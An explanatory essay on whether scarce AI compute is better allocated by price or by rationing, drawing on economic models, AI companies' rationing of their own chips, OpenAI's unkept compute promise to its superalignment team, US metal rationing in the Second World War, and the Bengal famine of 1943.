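The best-known argument for allocating by price is Friedrich Hayek's. He argued in 1945 that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, and that no planner can collect them. Neither a cloud company nor a government office knows which customers could wait until the weekend. If the rent rises from $3 an hour to $4, each customer decides which of its own jobs aren't worth the extra dollar, without having to convince anyone else that the others are urgent.

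Price also discourages waste. Early in 2026 several big technology companies urged employees to use AI tools as much as possible, and Meta said it would consider usage when judging performance. By June Meta was asking staff to use fewer tokens, according to The Indian Express's *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI models* (2026). A Microsoft division had told its engineers to wind down use of Anthropic's Claude Code, partly to save money and partly to move them to Microsoft's own tool. Some of the earlier use was probably worth less than it cost.

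Finally, the money buyers pay funds new supply. The Future of Freedom Foundation, an American libertarian group, concedes that people with less money do worse when goods are allocated by price. But it argues that every other method treats goods "like manna from heaven", as if how they are allocated had no effect on how many are produced.

That last argument is weaker when factories are full. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023), a post on an economics blog, points out that a jump in demand mostly increases output in a competitive industry, but mostly raises prices in a concentrated one with no spare capacity. The AI chip industry in 2026 is close to the second case, since new factories take years to open.

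### Weitzman's comparison of price and rations

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, compared two simple ways of sharing out a fixed supply. One is to sell it at the price that matches demand to supply, and the other is to give everyone the same ration. In the model, a user facing price *p* wants this quantity:

- *x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

*A* and *B* are the same for every user. *ε* is the user's need, measured by how much more or less it would buy than others with the same income. *λ* is the value of an extra dollar to the user, which is high for the poor and low for the rich. Across all users, *ε* averages zero and *λ* averages one. Weitzman assumes that need and income are unrelated.

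The ideal is for each user to get the average supply per person plus its own *ε*, which is what it would buy if everyone had the same income. Weitzman scores each method by the average squared distance from that ideal. Equal rations ignore need, so their error is the variance of need, V[*ε*]. Price responds to need, but the rich buy too much and the poor too little, which produces an error of *B*²*p̂*²V[*λ*], where *p̂* is the market-clearing price. The advantage of price over rations is the difference:

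- *δ* = V[*ε*] − *B*²*p̂*²V[*λ*]

Price does better when needs vary widely and incomes vary little. Rations do better when needs are similar and incomes are far apart.

For example, suppose four teams share 40 chips. Two of them ideally need 14 chips each, and the other two need six each. One team in each pair is rich and the other is poor, and a dollar matters three times as much to a poor team (*λ* is 1.5 for the poor and 0.5 for the rich, and *B* is 1). The market-clearing price is $5 at first. Then a boom makes every team want five more chips at any price, and because there are no new chips to buy, the price doubles to $10.

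| Team | Ideal | Equal ration | Sale at $5 | Sale at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need, rich | 14 | 10 | 16.5 | 19 |
| High need, poor | 14 | 10 | 11.5 | 9 |
| Low need, rich | 6 | 10 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Low need, poor | 6 | 10 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 16 | 6.25 | 25 |

At $5, allocating chips by price works better than rationing them, and the poor team with a high need gets more chips than the rich team with a low one. The order reverses at $8, so at $10 the rich team gets more and rationing works better. Incomes and the gap between high and low needs stay the same, but a higher price makes differences in income matter more. A market that allocated compute tolerably well in 2025 could therefore do it badly in 2026, after a steep rise in rental prices.

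Nobody can observe *λ* directly, so Weitzman also gives a version of the condition that uses only purchases. Price does better if the variance in demand among users with equal incomes is more than half the variance among all users. The result doesn't depend on squaring the errors, since Weitzman reached the same condition in a 1974 draft that measured users' benefits instead.

In the model, supply is fixed, so a high price never leads to a new factory. The model also leaves out who receives the money, which Weitzman warned might be the most important consideration of all. Both limitations matter a great deal for chips.

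### Newer models with poor buyers and resale

*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) examines what a regulator should do if it controls only one market and can't see who is poor. It finds that the competitive price is not always best. If the sellers as a group are poorer than the buyers, or the other way round, the regulator should tax trades and pay the proceeds to the poorer side. If one side is very unequal, and people's choices in the market reveal the inequality, a price control can be best even though it leads to rationing.

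The regulator might, for instance, offer buyers a high price with certain delivery or a low price with a risk of getting nothing. Buyers who accept the risk show that money matters to them. But in a 2018 draft, Dworczak and colleagues noted that the poorest buyers often don't buy at all, so a discount doesn't help them. This is a serious problem for compute because most academic AI researchers have no cloud budget and wouldn't gain from a cap on rents.

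*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard objection, that governments should deal with inequality through income tax and leave markets alone, is right only under strong assumptions. It can fail when people on the same income have different needs, as they do for medical care.

These arguments concern people, but most buyers of compute are companies. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) expects a market to be the best method when a government allocates resources to corporations, because the government can do more good by spending the revenue than by giving the average corporation a bargain. The paper also finds that if officials can identify a deserving group and pay it directly, giving the good free to the whole group is never the best policy. University laboratories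 and public hospitals are easy to identify, so on this reasoning a government should give them money to bid with rather than free chips.

A company can still be short of cash. Che, Gale and Kim (2012), in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, study buyers who may have a valuable use for an asset but can't borrow enough to pay for it, because lenders can't judge how profitable it will be. This describes many AI startups better than Weitzman's households do. Suppose 1,000 startups each want one block of compute and there are 250 blocks. The value of a block to a startup varies evenly from nothing to $1 million. So does the cash a startup can raise, and the two are unrelated. Che and colleagues' model then gives these average values for the blocks in use:

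- the best possible allocation: $875,000
- a free lottery with resale: about $783,000
- sale at the market price of $500,000: $750,000
- a free lottery without resale: $500,000

The lottery with resale beats the market because a startup with little money can keep a block it wins if it has a good use for it, while a winner without a good use can sell. But the gain over the market is only about 4 per cent, and banning resale would lose a third of the value the market achieves. The free lottery would also attract all 1,000 startups, including those that only want to sell a winning ticket. Che and colleagues suggest taxing resale and using the money to pay these speculators to stay away.

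### Why compute fits the models badly

Budgets differ far more for compute than for most goods. CNAS calculates that for every dollar Congress approved for the National AI Research Resource in 2026, the biggest cloud companies planned about $23,000 of capital spending. Taken literally, Weitzman's formula would probably favour equal rations, giving OpenAI and a university chemist the same number of chips. This would be absurd, since no one could train a leading model and most chemists would have more chips than they could use.

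Weitzman meant the comparison only for users whom officials can't easily tell apart, such as the research groups at one university or a hundred young startups. Even these users' needs vary over time, which is why fixed monthly quotas left chips idle at one university cluster.

Money and need are also connected in ways the model rules out. A household's wealth may have nothing to do with its need for medicine, but Anthropic has money for chips largely because customers pay for what its chips do. A high bid from such a company is partly evidence of a valuable use, though it may show only that investors are confident.

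Weitzman measures need by what users want for themselves, but the value of an urgent use may go to other people. If a hurricane forecast saves a town, the forecasters don't receive what the town would have paid, so they might bid too little for chips even if all bidders had equal incomes. This also complicates resale, because a forecasting team that receives free chips might rent them to an AI lab and spend the money on salaries. Both sides would be better off, but the public would lose the forecast. Weitzman made a similar point about trading ration tickets, which can leave every buyer and seller happier without getting the good to the people who need it most.

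Officials could ban resale, but then they would have to judge needs correctly in the initial allocation. That is harder for research than for medical care, because a doctor can examine a patient, but a lab may be the only one able to judge whether its training run is as urgent as it claims.

### How AI companies ration their own compute

AI companies often ration compute by means other than price. When demand for Claude outgrew Anthropic's capacity in early 2026, the company tightened its session limits and for a time doubled the allowance in off-peak hours. Customers who can run a job at night lose little by waiting, and those who can't still have the daytime allowance. An off-peak bonus therefore separates patient users from urgent ones regardless of wealth, which neither of Weitzman's methods does.

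Outages ration compute crudely, because they cut off hospitals and hobbyists alike. According to The Decoder, the service through which businesses connect their software to Claude worked 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. It was therefore down for about 23 hours, whereas the usual cloud standard of 99.99 per cent allows 13 minutes. Engineering faults, rather than a shortage of compute, may have caused some of the downtime. The customers affected were paying for what they used. One of them, the software company Retool, switched to OpenAI because of the outages, although its founder preferred Anthropic's model.

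AI labs have since begun to ration compute partly by price. In April OpenAI began charging business users of Codex, its programming tool, by the token instead of by the message. The Decoder describes large price rises as risky for labs that are competing for customers, which suggests that labs ration to protect their market share rather than to help users with urgent needs.

OpenAI also rationed compute among its own products. Its service for developers processed six billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had to decide which projects to shelve. Closing Sora freed compute for programming and business tools, which bring in more money, so an internal auction would probably have had the same result.

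Google's refusal of Meta is harder to explain by price. Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy for running Gemini, Google's AI model, and the shortfall delayed some of Meta's projects. Meta had been using Gemini to flag harmful posts and root out scams because it outperformed Meta's own Llama models at this, Quartz (2026) reports. This use was fairly urgent, since a scam warning is of little use after the victim has paid. Meta could also afford the capacity, as it planned capital spending of at least $115 billion that year.

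Google was itself short of compute and was paying SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to AI Central. It may have already promised its capacity to other customers. Whether Meta offered to pay more is unknown, since both companies declined to comment on the original Financial Times report. Meta moved much of the work to its own newer model, Muse Spark, so the refusal doesn't seem to have stopped its scam detection.

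### Research that competes with paying customers

Google's researchers compete with its search business and cloud customers for the company's TPU chips, according to Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Etzioni thinks a speculative project is in a weak position against a customer who brings in revenue. Google says it balances customers' needs against long-term research, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the company makes sure its AI lab has what it needs to build leading models.

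The lab has experimented with an internal market. Former employees say that in 2023 it gave researchers credits to spend on chips, at prices that could rise and fall with demand. vc.ru's *Три ИИ-исследователя на один TPU* reports that some researchers pooled their credits for joint projects and others used the credits of colleagues on holiday. Individual researchers still have credits, but the pool has shrunk as Google has put more compute into Gemini.

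Credits remove the advantage of private wealth, but someone has to decide how many each person gets. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that non-tradable points produce the best total result only if each user's budget is proportional to how much they value the scarce good. If managers could judge those values accurately, they could hand out the chips directly. The advantage of credits is that managers have to judge only a researcher's overall need, and the researcher can decide which experiments to run and when.

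Allocating compute by price has helped some projects that Google ranked low, because the researchers could leave and find investors. In summer 2025 Andrew Dai, then at Google's AI lab, showed Gemini photographs of a board game and found that it couldn't tell who was winning. He wanted to work on the problem but concluded that Google wouldn't provide enough compute, so he left to found a startup, Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin had left in 2024 for similar reasons and founded Reflection AI.

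That route is open only to research that investors expect to be profitable. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research, according to people the Wall Street Journal interviewed for the article in Hindustan Times. If the head of the lab couldn't get more compute for such work, a junior researcher with no commercial plan probably has little chance of getting it inside or outside the company.

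### OpenAI's promise to safety research

Safety research has the same problem, and OpenAI once tried to solve it with a quota. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by that date to this work over the next four years.

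Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with its work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not of what it acquired later. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year, that fifth would have been only about 0.6 per cent of the total by the end of 2025. The real share would have been somewhat higher, because "secured" compute presumably included chips ordered but not yet delivered. The announcement also gave no schedule for spreading the compute over the four years, so outsiders had no simple way to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

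Little public evidence shows whether safety's share has risen since. Labs don't routinely publish the figure, and safety work is hard to separate from product work. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the product easier to sell.

Some safety research fits the definition of an urgent use. A test for dangerous behaviour is most valuable before a model's release, and many of the people it protects are not the lab's customers. Managers who allocate compute by revenue will therefore tend to give this research too little. But OpenAI's quota didn't solve the problem, because the people who had promised the chips could withhold them, and nobody outside the company could make them keep the promise.

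### What would show that price fails urgent users

The strongest evidence against allocating chips by price would be a case in which independent experts had judged a user's work highly valuable, the user offered the going rent or all the money it had, and the chips still went to a less valuable use. The evidence would also have to show how much money, how many lives or which discoveries were lost because of the delay.

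None of the well-documented cases has all of these features. Nobody has published how much the delay hurt the startup that couldn't rent 120 GPUs. Krea paid more but got its chips. The intelligence agencies lacked suitable buildings as well as chips. Meta had plenty of money, and Dai lost out to Google's managers rather than to a higher bidder. Many university researchers can't afford to bid, so rental prices don't reflect their need. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that price allocates compute well.

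A public compute programme could collect better evidence. Its reviewers rank applications before the projects' outcomes are known, and they can approve only as many as the available chips allow. Researchers could follow the projects just above and just below the cutoff. For those below it, they could record whether the team tried to rent chips, at what price it gave up, and how much later it finished. They would also need to find out from cloud companies what those chips were used for instead. If most rejected teams rented chips elsewhere and finished a few weeks late, price would be doing little harm. If many teams gave up projects that reviewers had rated highly, while the chips they couldn't afford were used to rank videos, there would be a much stronger case that the shortage is a problem of allocation.

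## Rationing metals in the Second World War

A government can also take scarce goods out of the market and decide who gets them. The fullest record of this comes from the United States in the Second World War, when officials rationed steel, copper and aluminium. They began with priority ratings, which determined whose orders were filled first, and later moved to quotas, which fixed the amount of metal each programme received. Because the government also controlled prices, a factory short of copper could not outbid the others. Officials used both methods on the same metals within about three years, so the two can be compared, although supply was growing throughout.

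### Jumping the queue

The ratings began in the summer of 1940 with a few special military orders, according to *Defensive War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war administration. A supplier had to fill higher-rated orders first, even if lower-rated ones had been waiting longer. The grades were A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions, so A-1 came before A-2. A contractor could pass its rating on to its own suppliers. A tank factory with an A-1 contract could put A-1 on its orders for steel plate, bearings and anything else it thought it needed, so officials in Washington did not have to trace every part.

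This was quick to set up and worked well enough while military orders were a small part of factory output. But the officials who issued ratings had little reason to give a low one. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) points out that an official who marked every contract A-1 could not be blamed if one of them ran late. Contractors treated their subcontracts the same way. Soon so many orders were rated A-1 that the grade no longer put anyone ahead, and in November 1941 officials split it into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j. They later added AA and AAA above these. People at the time called this priority inflation.

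New grades could not solve the problem, because a rating neither limited the quantity of metal nor expired. In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive. One of the Board's committees divided each quarter's expected supply of metal among the military services and other agencies, but the officials who issued ratings exceeded those amounts. A top rating became a "hunting license" that let a factory look for steel but did not guarantee it would find any. In June 1942 manufacturers submitted as many as 130,000 applications for ratings a week.

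When orders had equal ratings, suppliers filled the oldest first. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Bureau of the Budget's history, reports that the Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for another year while an urgent Army order waited. Some shipyards held steel that they could not use for 18 months, while the country badly needed escort ships to fight submarines.

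Even the atomic bomb project did not start with the top rating. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's official history, explains that a high rating might have attracted attention. The project had AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. But its managers could put AAA on particular orders when they could justify it, and because few people could use that rating, it still moved an order to the front.

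### The dispute over how much America could make

By 1942 the military was ordering more than the country could produce, and no ranking of the orders would have changed that. In the first six months of the year, the government placed more than $100 billion of contracts, which was more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year.

The challenge came from the Board's Planning Committee, chaired by Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old economist. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in measuring national income, ran its research. They compared the military's plans with the country's income, workforce and raw materials. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the first results, from February 1942. The country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and military construction in 1942, out of a national income of $105–110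 billion, and about $60 billion in 1943. The military had already scheduled $47 billion for 1942, and a separate tally of the services' plans came to about $60 billion. Nelson decided to aim for the higher goal anyway.

Time magazine had described Nathan as "an all-out expansionist" on production, but in October he told the Board that plans for 1943 had reached $115 billion, about $45 billion too much. The economists' main opponents were General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply; his Navy counterpart, Admiral Robinson; and Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, according to *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a Hoover Institution review of a book about the dispute. Somervell thought that putting civilian agencies in charge of war production was a plot by "leftists to take over the country", HistoryNet reports.

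The economists argued that setting targets far out of reach could reduce output. Factories would start more weapons than they could finish, each would run out of something different, and the metal would sit in half-built machines. Nathan's committee found that manufacturers were ahead of schedule on the easy items and behind on the hard ones, though a usable weapon often needed both. The government was also paying for new factories that would never have enough metal or workers. There was a reasonable argument that impossible targets would make everyone try harder, and industry did produce about 10 per cent more in 1942 than the economists had thought possible, but that was still far below the $60 billion in the services' plans.

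The economists largely won. Between February and November, the Army cut its supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion to $31 billion, roughly what industry delivered. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) traces a key decision about the size of the armed forces to the same dispute.

Nathan and Kuznets had diagnosed a supply problem, since no priority rule could have produced $115 billion of war goods. But the remedy available in 1942 was mostly to cut production targets. That made the metal much easier to allocate, because officials no longer had to divide it among programmes that could never be finished.

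### From ratings to quotas

The Board's first replacement for the ratings was the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory in the second half of 1942. Each factory filed a form listing its products, its orders and the metal it already had. The Board added up the requests and told each factory how much of each metal it could buy. If the Board had to cut a factory's copper, it could cut the steel too, so that the factory would not receive steel it couldn't use. From the forms, the Board also learned of large stocks that factories had not needed to declare before.

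But the Board was trying to plan for thousands of factories from Washington. Parts makers often did not know which weapon their parts would go into. Critics pointed out that if the Board lost a factory's form, the factory would have to close, even if it made a vital piece of a bombsight. The Army also opposed the plan, perhaps partly because it would have replaced the Army's own system of ratings.

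Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board that September, then shut the rival groups in a room with some British advisers, whose country already allocated steel by quota. The result was the Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced on 2 November 1942. It worked in five steps:

1. Manufacturers reported how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed for each product.
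2. The agencies that ordered the products, such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, added up these needs and sent the totals to the Board.
3. A committee of the Board compared the totals with the metal it expected the mills to make, and gave each agency a share.
4. Each agency cut its plans to fit its share and divided the metal among its main contractors.
5. The contractors passed on part of their metal to their own suppliers as numbered allotments, which worked like ration tickets. A supplier sent the number to a mill with its order.

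Firms that sold standard products to many customers got their metal directly from the Board. Cheating carried a fine of $10,000, a year in prison or both. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) described the purpose of allocations as having materials arrive "at the right time, and not before the right time".

According to Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the real novelty of Eberstadt's plan was that ratings no longer decided who got metal. Once the committee had divided the metal, every programme with a share had an equal right to delivery. The plan was also less ambitious than its predecessor. The Board controlled three metals instead of a long list of materials, and left the details to the agencies and contractors, who knew more about them.

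An agency's seat on the committee mattered a great deal. Even before the quotas, the military had taken most of the metal, sometimes at the expense of railways, mining machinery and workers' housing, which had equally good claims to it. Under the plan, civilian users depended on officials at the Board to argue their case.

### An example with steel and copper

Suppose mills can make 100 tons of steel and 50 tons of copper in a quarter. A tank, a ship's engine and a locomotive each take two tons of steel and one ton of copper. The Army wants 30 tanks, the Navy wants 30 engines and the railways want ten locomotives. Together they need 140 tons of steel and 70 tons of copper.

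The Army and the Navy both have the top rating, so each mill serves whichever of them ordered first. The Army ordered first at the steel mill and the Navy at the copper mill, so the Army gets all the steel it wants but only 20 tons of copper, and the Navy gets all the copper it wants but only 40 tons of steel. Each can finish 20 machines. The tank factory has 20 tons of steel left over and the engine factory has ten tons of copper left over. The leftover metal is exactly what the railways needed.

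| Product | Wanted | Steel and copper under ratings | Finished | Steel and copper under quotas | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 30 | 60 and 20 tons | 20 | 40 and 20 tons | 20 |
| Ship's engines | 30 | 40 and 30 tons | 20 | 40 and 20 tons | 20 |
| Locomotives | 10 | none | 0 | 20 and 10 tons | 10 |

With quotas, the country gets the same number of tanks and engines, plus ten locomotives. But ratings would have wasted no metal if the Army alone had held the top rating and the Navy the next one. The Army would have built all 30 tanks and the Navy 20 engines, which would have used up the metal. The waste comes from giving the top rating to more orders than the mills can fill.

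Quotas also depend on good information. If a tank really takes three tons of steel, the Army's 40 tons are enough for only 13 tanks, and seven tons of its copper sit unused. Even with perfect information, the country gets 20 fewer machines than it wanted under quotas.

### What the quotas changed

Munitions output rose by 78 per cent between 1942 and 1943, from $31.6 billion to $56.4 billion at constant prices. The journalist Eliot Janeway credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the increase in an influential 1951 book, and many historians followed him. R. Elberton Smith, in the Army's official history, compared the plan's launch to D-Day. Paul Koistinen took a more moderate view, that the plan was a very important part of a larger effort.

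Landon-Lane and Rockoff collected these verdicts to dispute them, including the one in Rockoff's own earlier work. Their main evidence is the timing. The plan came into partial use in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Kuznets estimated that total war output rose by only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of that year. Statistical tests on the monthly figures date the big acceleration to January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and the next major change, a slowdown, to late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition was the only category to speed up in between, and it did so in February 1943, before the plan started.

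The Board's records of its own quotas also suggest that metal was no longer very short. For the last quarter of 1943, they give these amounts as percentages of the expected supply:

| Metal | Agencies asked for | Board gave agencies | Agencies gave main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 127% | 109% | 103% |
| Alloy steel | 122% | 108% | 100% |
| Copper | 131% | 105% | 96% |
| Aluminium | 103% | 93% | 88% |

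The Board gave out more steel than it expected the mills to make, possibly to keep pressure on them. The agencies had asked for even more, partly because they expected a cut. Yet they did not pass on everything they received. Smith's explanations include exaggerated requests, programmes that shrank after the Board had set the quotas, and agencies holding some metal back for emergencies. Only the last of these suggests that metal was scarce. Agencies desperate for copper would hardly have left part of their ration unused.

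Some users got around the quotas. According to one account that Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite, the office that allocated aluminium to aircraft makers overstated its needs for about two quarters and kept what amounted to two sets of books. Aircraft production still continued to grow.

The timing is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge in production, but weaker evidence about whether the right weapons got the metal. Officials could have moved steel from ships not needed until 1945 to landing craft needed in 1944 without changing the monthly total. The historian Alan Milward believed that without the plan there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. His claim is most plausible for carbon steel, the metal in shortest supply, for which contractors' quotas still slightly exceeded supply.

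The plan also took many thousands of people and a great deal of time to run, according to Gropman. It did not become compulsory until eight months after it was announced, partly because the Board struggled to find people who understood metals and were willing to move to Washington. Nelson had dismissed Eberstadt by then. He later complained that contractors were already looking for metal on the market by the time their requests reached the Board.

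### What else increased production

Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare 1942 to the California gold rush. The government offered high prices and took on much of the risk, and companies rushed in. After-tax corporate profits rose by about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. Critics had accused Alcoa, the aluminium maker, of expanding too slowly before the war. Once a government corporation offered it profitable, low-risk contracts, Alcoa built new plants and tripled production between 1941 and 1943.

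The gold rush explains the growth in supply well, but officials were also allocating metal in 1942 by banning civilian uses, a cruder method than quotas. Nelson's orders of February and May 1942 stopped production of more than 400 civilian products made with iron and steel. Other orders banned particular uses of a scarce metal, such as chrome trim on cars. To write such a ban, officials only needed to know that a tank and a ship's engine were each worth more than the trim, without deciding which of the two was worth more.

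These bans came into force more than a year before the quotas, while output was still climbing fast. It is unclear how much of the growth the bans explain. They also bankrupted many small firms that could not get metal or switch to war work, while about 100 large companies received most of the military contracts.

Parts were also a bottleneck. In some quarters there was enough steel for every ship but not enough valves or motors, and suppliers still filled orders for these parts by rating and date. When the rubber, aviation fuel and escort-ship programmes competed for parts, the head of the rubber programme had to settle for 43.6 per cent of what he wanted, Time reported. The Board was already scheduling deliveries of a few scarce parts, such as compressors and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it extended this control to more parts. In June it began to trace some parts to the particular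 ships and tanks they were for, but the paperwork became unworkable and it simplified the tracing in early 1944.

### Why an essential good may not need to come first

Ratings and quotas both require someone to decide which uses are essential. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) that this is often the wrong question. He studied Britain's food supply in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. Nothing looks more essential than food, and Britain imported a large part of it, which made the country vulnerable to an enemy that cut off its shipping. Britain avoided starvation by adapting. In the world wars, farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain and potatoes, which feed many more people per acre than cattle do, and millers kept more of each grain of wheat in the flour. People ate a duller diet, and the country had to divert labour and machinery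 to farming.

For Olson, the damage from losing a good depends on how much it costs to manage without it. The American Navy once insisted on aluminium for its ships' furniture when aircraft makers needed the metal. Warships were essential, but their furniture could be made of steel or wood. An official who ranked users, and put the Navy near the top, would have given the aluminium to furniture, where it was easiest to replace.

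The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose a hospital has a project worth $1 million that it could run on older chips for an extra $20,000, and an advertising company has one worth $100,000 that it can run only on new chips. If only one block of new chips is available, giving it to the hospital saves $20,000, while giving it to the advertiser creates $100,000 of value. The chips are therefore worth more to the advertiser, even though the hospital's project is worth ten times as much. Similarly, much of Meta's scam detection could move from Google's model to Meta's own, even though the work looked urgent.

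Substitution takes time, however. A farmer who ploughs up a pasture in autumn gets no grain until the next summer. If the hospital needs its result tonight and adapting its software to older chips would take a month, it cannot use those chips as a substitute. A country can also have enough food in total while some of its people cannot afford any, as in the Bengal famine of 1943. Officials who follow Olson's reasoning therefore need to ask an applicant what it would do without the chips, how long that would take and whether it could pay.

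### How far chips resemble metals

Chips are at least as easy to control at the source as metals were. The Board steered much of the economy by rationing three metals because almost every weapon contained them. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on TSMC and three memory makers. But like wartime weapons production, AI computing needs several inputs at once. A government that gave a university 1,000 chips but no building with the power to run them would repeat the mistake of handing out steel without valves.

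Metals and chips both vary more than the totals suggest. Gropman counts 13 categories of carbon steel and 21 classes of aluminium shapes and alloys under the plan, each with its own allocation. A quota in H100-equivalents would also hide differences between chips, such as in memory.

But Washington had powers over metal that it does not have over chips. American mills made the steel, whereas TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. The Defense Production Act still allows the US government to put priority ratings on orders, but it is much easier to enforce a rating on an American cloud company than on a factory in Tainan. In 1943 the government was also the final customer for most of the goods made from the rationed metal. It could shrink a tank programme and know roughly how many tons of steel that would save. The main users of compute are private companies, and a research project has no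 fixed list of materials. An AI lab can use a smaller model, run fewer experiments or find a use for ten times as many chips, so it would be harder for officials to tell whether a lab had inflated its request.

A ton of steel can also go into only one tank, but a chip can serve a laboratory this week and a hospital the next, so a bad allocation of chips is easier to reverse. Leaving chips idle wastes more, however, because steel left in a shipyard can still be used 18 months later, while an unused hour of computing is lost. Fixed quarterly quotas would therefore waste more compute than metal unless their holders could lend out what they weren't using, as Alibaba's departments do.

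The biggest difference is how quickly supply can grow. Alcoa tripled its output in two years, and by the time the quotas became compulsory there was nearly enough metal to go round. Chip factories take much longer to add, so chips could still be scarce even if a quota took eight months to set up. To start that soon, the quota would need to be simpler than the wartime plan. A ban on a few low-value uses, or a top priority rating for a very small number of orders, would be quicker still.

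## Famine, petrol and vaccines: when rules changed who went without

American officials rationed metals while output was rising, and their own government bought most of the goods made from them. Rules about scarce goods are more dangerous when supply is falling, or when the people who lose out have no say in them. Both conditions applied in Bengal in 1943, when a famine killed two to three million people. Economists still disagree about whether there was too little rice or whether it went to the wrong people, which is much the same argument as the one about the compute shortage.

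### Sen's explanation of the Bengal famine

Japan captured Rangoon in March 1942, which cut off imports of Burmese rice to Bengal, a province of British India. In October a cyclone struck Bengal's western coast, and a fungal disease spread through the main rice crop, harvested at the end of the year. In Calcutta, rice cost about 10 rupees a maund (roughly 37 kilograms) in November. The price doubled in five months, and in the second half of 1943 it reached 40 rupees on the city's black market and 80 in parts of eastern Bengal.

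In *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen denied that a lack of food explained the famine. He applied the idea of an entitlement, meaning the food a person can get by growing it, buying it or having a right to it. If the price of rice doubles and the price of fish stays the same, a fisherman's catch buys half as much rice, and he can starve even when the shops are full.

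Sen's main evidence was a comparison with 1941, when there was no famine. By his figures, Bengal had at least 11 per cent more food in 1943 than in 1941, or about 9 per cent more per person, as his critic Bowbrick sets out in *Professor Sen's version*. The difference was in who could afford it. Wartime spending pushed up food prices, while the earnings of farm labourers, fishermen and craftsmen lagged far behind, according to *Sen (1981): Poverty and Famines*, a summary of his later book.

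Government decisions made this worse. *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) describes how officials favoured Calcutta, where up to a million workers produced more than half of India's war goods. In December 1942 they seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around the city to feed its "priority classes". They also removed rice from coastal districts, and took or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people to keep them from a Japanese invasion force. The loss of the boats deprived fishermen and boatmen of their living and made food more expensive to move.

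An invented district of 100 households shows how much these changes can matter. Each household normally eats ten bags of rice a year. Half live in a town, a quarter are better-off villagers and a quarter are poor villagers, who get whatever the others leave. War wages let each town household buy 12 bags instead of ten.

| Rice available | Town wages | Bags per town household | Bags per better-off village household | Bags per poor village household |
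|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bags | Normal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 bags | War | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 900 bags | Normal | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 900 bags | War | 12 | 10 | 2 |

With a normal harvest, higher wages in town reduce the poor villagers' food by 40 per cent. A harvest 10 per cent below normal has the same effect when wages don't change. Together, the two leave the poor with a fifth of what they need. An observer who saw only the last row could not tell whether to blame the harvest or the wages, and removing either cause would triple what the poor had to eat.

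### The dispute over the harvest

Sen's critics think that there was much less rice than he estimated. Food supplies in 1943 came mainly from the crop harvested at the end of 1942, which nobody had measured well. Bowbrick notes that grain traders thought the Department of Agriculture had overestimated the crop. They invested on that assumption and made a lot of money, which is some evidence that they were right, though their own buying would have helped push up the price. Supplies also included stocks left over from the previous year, which a comparison of harvests leaves out. Bengal's food commissioner, Henry Braund, called these stocks "precarious".

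The historian Mark Tauger pointed to plant scientists who believe that the fungus caused a serious shortage. Tauger and Sen also disagreed, in an exchange of letters, about whether Sen's data were only crop forecasts. Sen replied that he had used a table in the official famine report that corrected the forecasts. Tauger answered in The New York Review of Books that the figures in Sen's book came from the report's uncorrected table.

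Estimates made at the time also disagreed. In February 1943 a Bengal minister put rice production at 6.9 million tons and the province's needs at 9.3 million, a gap of 26 per cent. A leading merchant, allowing for stocks and the next small harvest, thought the shortage was only a million tons, or about 11 per cent. Even a normal crop of nine million tons provided less than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or the equivalent.

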